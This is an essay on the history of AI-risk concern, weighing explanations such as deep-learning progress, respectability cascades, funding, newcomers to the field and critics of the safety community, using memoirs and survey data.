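| January 2011 | The Future of Humanity Institute holds its first conference on AI |
| 2012 | Large neural networks start to succeed |
| 2013 | Stuart Russell begins to speak publicly about the risk |
| April 2014 | Stephen Hawking, Russell and others publish their warning |
| Summer 2014 | *Superintelligence* appears |
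| October 2014 | Elon Musk compares AI to "summoning the demon" |
| January 2015 | The Puerto Rico conference, the open letter and Musk's $10 million |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google; the statement on extinction |

### How far to trust the accounts

Much of this history comes from people who took part in it. Sandberg, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute almost from its start, warned that his final report on it would "not be unbiased, nor complete". He conceded that his list of the institute's research "may look like claiming credit", and wrote that outside associates had contributed "the lion's share of field building" on many topics. He was still sometimes generous to the institute, crediting it with pioneering systematic surveys of what experts believe about AI, although Donald Michie had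 polled computer scientists in 1972.

Later accounts also get dates wrong. Sandberg puts the Puerto Rico conference in 2015 in his text and 2016 in a caption. Campos and Schiff, scholars writing about the movement's donors, date the institute's founding two years too early and *Superintelligence* one year too early. They also present *Concrete Problems* as a product of OpenAI, although only one of its six authors worked there. By the time Ough interviewed the institute's staff for his 2025 book, the details of its founding had become unclear. According to what he calls "FHI lore", Bostrom won over the donor James Martin at an Oxford dinner. Martin has since died, and Bostrom can no longer remember which dinner happened when.

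In his recollections, the AI researcher David Krueger at first implied that Russell had started speaking out after *Superintelligence* was published, but he then checked and found that Russell had already raised the subject on a conference panel in 2013. His mistake shows how easy it is to remember the famous book as having come first and prompted everything else.

Memoirs also come mostly from people who stayed in AI safety. A student who heard the argument for catastrophic risk in 2015, found it weak and went on to work on computer vision has little reason to write about it. The available accounts therefore probably overrepresent people it persuaded.

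### Progress in deep learning

If progress had been the main cause, concern should have appeared first among deep-learning researchers, who saw the progress earliest and understood it best. Bart Selman's explanation from about 2014 roughly implies this.

Krueger remembers nearly the opposite. He entered the field to join the deep-learning boom that began in 2012, and became a graduate student in Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio led one of the main research groups. He recalls that Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who were among those closest to the progress, all played down the danger. Their methods were finally working after years out of favour, and Krueger suspects that none of them wanted to hear that this might be bad news. The researchers around him dismissed Russell, the leading insider who was worried, as a specialist in "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that machine learning had displaced.

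Advances in machine learning did not start the early community's own turn to AI either. Ough writes that the institute's staff turned to AI in the early 2010s, as machine learning advanced, but Sandberg gives earlier dates. Bostrom began his book in 2009, planning one chapter on AI, but that chapter grew until it took over the book. By January 2011, the year before the breakthrough in neural networks, he had an early manuscript to hand out at the institute's conference, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke.

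The explanation fits the 2020s much better. Hinton and Bengio changed their public positions within months of ChatGPT's release, and both said they now expected powerful AI sooner. The surge in safety papers came at about the same time.

Krueger also thinks that researchers eventually changed their minds because of technology, after argument had failed to persuade them, but through a different mechanism. In his view, large language models showed machine-learning researchers that the problems the safety community had discussed for more than a decade were real and mattered in practice. A researcher whose chatbot doesn't follow instructions has a problem to study, whenever she expects human-level AI. This might help explain why support for safety research rose so much between 2016 and 2022, even though researchers' forecasts for human-level AI moved by only a year. But most researchers hadn't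 used a large language model for much of that period, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Who made the subject respectable

In *Give Up Seventy Percent Of The Way Through The Hyperstitious Slur Cascade*, Scott Alexander recalls coining "respectability cascade" in 2019 for what happens when more respectable people sign on to something taboo, which makes it less taboo for others. An index to his blog quotes a fuller description from 2021 under that term. In the 2021 description, "extremely non-respectable people" who don't mind being cast out speak openly first. Everyone attacks them, but they survive, and this encourages people with slightly more to lose. Alexander's examples there are atheism and gay rights.

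If something similar happened with AI risk, less respected people should generally have spoken up before more respected ones, and researchers' public statements should have changed faster than their beliefs. The surveys fit the second prediction well, since the median estimate of the danger was the same in 2023 as in 2016. Russell's report that senior colleagues were already taking the problem seriously in private fits it too.

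The order in which people spoke up fits this account less well. The first two fit: Yudkowsky had no degree, and Bostrom, who came next, had an Oxford post but was a philosopher. But Russell, the most respectable AI researcher of the group, spoke up before Hawking, Musk or Bostrom's book had made it easier. He wasn't entirely alone, since in September 2013 he gave the keynote address at a conference on the philosophy of AI that the Future of Humanity Institute hosted in Oxford. It is hard to tell whether the institute was supplying Russell with arguments or benefiting from his reputation.

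A bigger difficulty is that Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky were all highly respected, and their warnings set off no cascade. Something else must have been different in 2014, and the obvious candidate is that AI had begun to work and large companies were buying it. This progress may have mattered at first because it gave famous people a reason to speak and reporters a reason to listen, even though it did not persuade most deep-learning researchers.

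People who were there disagree about who got others to talk openly about AI risk. Someone who worked at MIRI in 2014 recalled that Hawking's article had a negligible effect and Musk's remarks a huge one. In this person's view, Hawking's careful tone made the subject seem delicate, while Musk spoke bluntly, and few people called his remarks a gaffe, though reporters expected everyone to. Another member of the community replied that Musk had been reacting to *Superintelligence*, which was academic in tone and published by a university press, so perhaps the sober approach deserved the credit. Neither could show what would have happened without the event the other thought decisive.

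In his *Book Review* (2020) of Russell's *Human Compatible*, Alexander called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "unabashedly a weird book" and wrote that Russell's "somehow makes risk from superintelligence not sound weird". But Russell's book came out in 2019, several years after the open letter, the first large grants and the first safety workshops, so it cannot have been what first made the subject acceptable.

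AGI safety also became respectable faster in some places than in others. In 2022 a reader commenting on *the inordinately slow spread of good agi conversations in ml* described an early job in a big technology company's AI laboratory, where raising the subject was a faux pas even over lunch. Colleagues found it distracting, and rude because it implied that their work was harmful. It also marked the speaker as "one of those LessWrong people". The commenter thought that most researchers learn which ethical problems are theirs from the people around them, as had happened with fairness, and that good arguments did little to change this. The account is one anonymous person's memory of a group that was not trying to build AGI, but it is evidence that the taboo outlasted the open letter in at least one laboratory.

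Krueger met with more courtesy but not much more interest. By about 2016 he could tell strangers at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say that was cool and describe their own research, and when he asked whether they were worried, they said not really. He felt they were treating him like a cult member and politely changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs. He recalls that Bengio had moved fairly quickly from something like "this is nonsense" to the view that a few people should probably think about it. This kind of acceptance makes it easier to write a thesis on safety, but people can hold it without thinking the danger is likely.

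### A problem to work on and money to do it

If restating the problem in machine-learning terms had been the main cause, safety research should have spread through the field soon after *Concrete Problems* appeared in 2016. This explanation has some support. Sandberg writes that the institute's members began to publish regularly at AI conferences partly because practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety. Krueger credits *Concrete Problems*, and the first safety workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with giving the subject some legitimacy.

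But the restatement came more than a year after the open letter, so it cannot explain why researchers signed the letter. Its effect on research was also slow. Three years later, the three main machine-learning conferences together accepted only nine papers on the safety of advanced AI. Researchers had well-defined problems by 2016, but most took up the subject only after language models had made the problems hard to avoid.

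The restatement also changed what researchers were asked to accept. Campos and Schiff describe a shift of power in 2015 and 2016 from the circle around MIRI to people such as Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. This second group thought the technical problems were less intractable and that AI would improve gradually, leaving time to learn from experiments. By the summer of 2017, staff at some of the movement's main organisations were saying that a different picture of the risk had replaced Bostrom and Yudkowsky's. A machine-learning researcher who began to take AI safety seriously in those years may have agreed with Amodei and still thought Yudkowsky was wrong.

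Donors could have caused the change only if their money had arrived first. The Future of Humanity Institute is a useful test, because Sandberg lists its income. From 2005 to 2016 its main backers gave it roughly £4.2 million. About 60 per cent came from Martin's school at Oxford, and a fifth from a reinsurance company that wanted help with its catastrophe models. In the early years, staff sometimes had to work on less relevant topics instead of AI to bring in money. Funding rose substantially after *Superintelligence* succeeded. In 2018 Open Philanthropy alone granted £13.3 million, more than three times that earlier total. Much of the grant went unspent because the university's philosophy faculty restricted hiring.

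Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute also followed the conference that impressed him. In both cases large donations came after the subject had gained attention, so they explain how many people could afford to work on safety better than why researchers became willing to discuss it. Small early donations are harder to dismiss as a cause of that change, because without Martin's there might have been no Future of Humanity Institute, and perhaps no *Superintelligence*.

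### New researchers and old opinions

Attitudes in a field can change without anyone in it changing their mind, because newcomers may think differently from the people already there. If this were the main cause, younger researchers should be much more concerned than older ones, and few established researchers should have changed their minds.

The arrival of new researchers could explain the change in the surveys. The share of respondents who wanted more safety research rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in 2022. If researchers who were in the field in 2016 kept the same views, and newcomers made up half of the 2022 respondents, then 87 per cent of the newcomers must have wanted more safety research, since half of 49 plus half of 87 is 68. If newcomers made up three quarters of respondents, which is plausible in a field that was growing so quickly, the figure falls to about 74 per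 cent. Only answers from the same people at both dates could show how much of the rise came from newcomers.

In 2023, veterans gave only somewhat lower estimates of the danger itself than other respondents did. The best-known researchers to change their minds, Hinton and Bengio, were also veterans, while LeCun kept his opinion.

Newcomers to the leading laboratories do not seem to have joined because they shared the founders' fears either, though the evidence is thin. Other commenters on *the inordinately slow spread of good agi conversations in ml* were surprised to learn that OpenAI had not made sure the people it hired were convinced of the risk. One knew a few people at DeepMind and said none of them worked there mainly to reduce the risk.

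### Critics of the network

Some scholars explain the change by how the safety community recruits, funds and persuades. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the community decides what counts as knowledge, analysing its web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a newcomer might read the forums, take the career advice, win an essay prize and then join an organisation whose research the forums discuss. As members move into companies, universities and policy organisations, they bring the community's assumptions into debates about AI.

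In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace seven movements to twentieth-century eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the same discriminatory attitudes persist in the effort to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because they think nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety.

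*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) summarises both works as criticising the field's ties to these movements for fostering ideological sameness and excluding other voices. It adds that AI safety has since broadened in response to such criticism. Campos and Schiff quote two other critics who describe the field as a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff also report that donors had to choose people without the usual signs of competence, because there were no established courses and credentials, and that much of the research appeared on forums without formal peer review.

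These critics suggest that a small, well-funded network made its own concern look like a consensus, which would be a serious objection to much of the evidence about what researchers believe. The network did produce much of that evidence. Bostrom co-wrote one of the early surveys, and Sandberg counts the 2016 survey of machine-learning authors among the institute's work. The Future of Life Institute organised the letters and chose the guests at its conferences. Even a sympathetic reader of *the inordinately slow spread of good agi conversations in ml* thought the arguments were widely accepted among effective altruists mostly because people who find them convincing are the ones who stay to discuss them.

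Still, few of the survey respondents had thought a great deal about the subject, so most of them were not members of the network. The network's own surveys kept reporting a median of 5 per cent, so if it was trying to manufacture a consensus that catastrophe was likely, it failed. It was much more successful at deciding which questions people asked, and a survey that asks about extinction produces headlines about it even if the respondents worry more about other things.

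The charge also has limits, because Wiener and Good warned of the danger long before there was a network, and Russell spoke up before large donors were interested.

Gebru and Torres are right that much of the early community came out of transhumanism. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Sandberg all belonged to the Extropians, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, as Ough records. But an idea's origin does not show whether it is true. In *Book Review* (2019), which discusses a journalist's book about the LessWrong community, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained that outsiders almost never judged the community's ideas "on a scale from true to false, rather than from quirky to offensive". Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe how the community works, so they also leave largely open whether its ideas are true.

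Gebru and Torres are closer to the safety community on testing than the tone of the dispute suggests. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, accepts that no finite set of tests can fully establish that a general-purpose system is safe. He also gives some support to the complaint about weak checking. In his pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie did all the coding himself. He did not code comparable papers from ordinary machine learning, so the result does not show that alignment researchers check each other's work less than other machine-learning researchers do. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations or remaining uncertainty.

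### Whether the argument had been won

Some members and former critics of the community came to think that events had proved it right. Sandberg wrote that many of the institute's topics had once drawn "sneers of derision" but later became respectable. He also wrote that the progress of the 2010s had vindicated its early attention to AI "to some extent". The journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists in 2015 and then published a sceptical article about its preoccupation with AI. He has since written that he was obviously wrong. He had assumed that if the danger were real, computer scientists, insurers and banks would already be preparing for it. Matthews now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

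A reader who replied to Matthews now accepted that the community had been right about how fast AI would improve, but he was much less sure that its work had made anyone safer. Companies might have studied how their models work anyway, since customers want products they can trust. The community predicted both rapid progress and great danger, and so far the evidence for rapid progress is much stronger.

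Yudkowsky never thought the argument was won. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he described an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 per cent of the time. He argued that a fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that nobody will look foolish for leaving. He expected no such signal for AGI, and thought researchers would keep taking their cue from calm colleagues however impressive the systems became.

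Yudkowsky was partly wrong about this. ChatGPT and the 2023 statement made it much easier for researchers to express alarm without looking foolish, but they did not produce the response he thought the danger required. Companies competed harder after ChatGPT, and the AI Impacts survey in October 2023 found no increase in researchers' estimates of the risk. Yudkowsky had already written in 2022 that the field of AI safety was making almost no progress on the problems that would prove fatal. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

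Soares was more hopeful about public discussion. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he pointed to the advance praise for the book, some of it from people who had started out sceptical, as a sign that the world was ready to talk openly, though he added, "The job isn't done yet." Publishers print only favourable blurbs, so the praise is weak evidence of what most readers thought. Krueger is warier. He first thought the subject was going mainstream in about 2016, was disappointed, and says the same thing happened again later.
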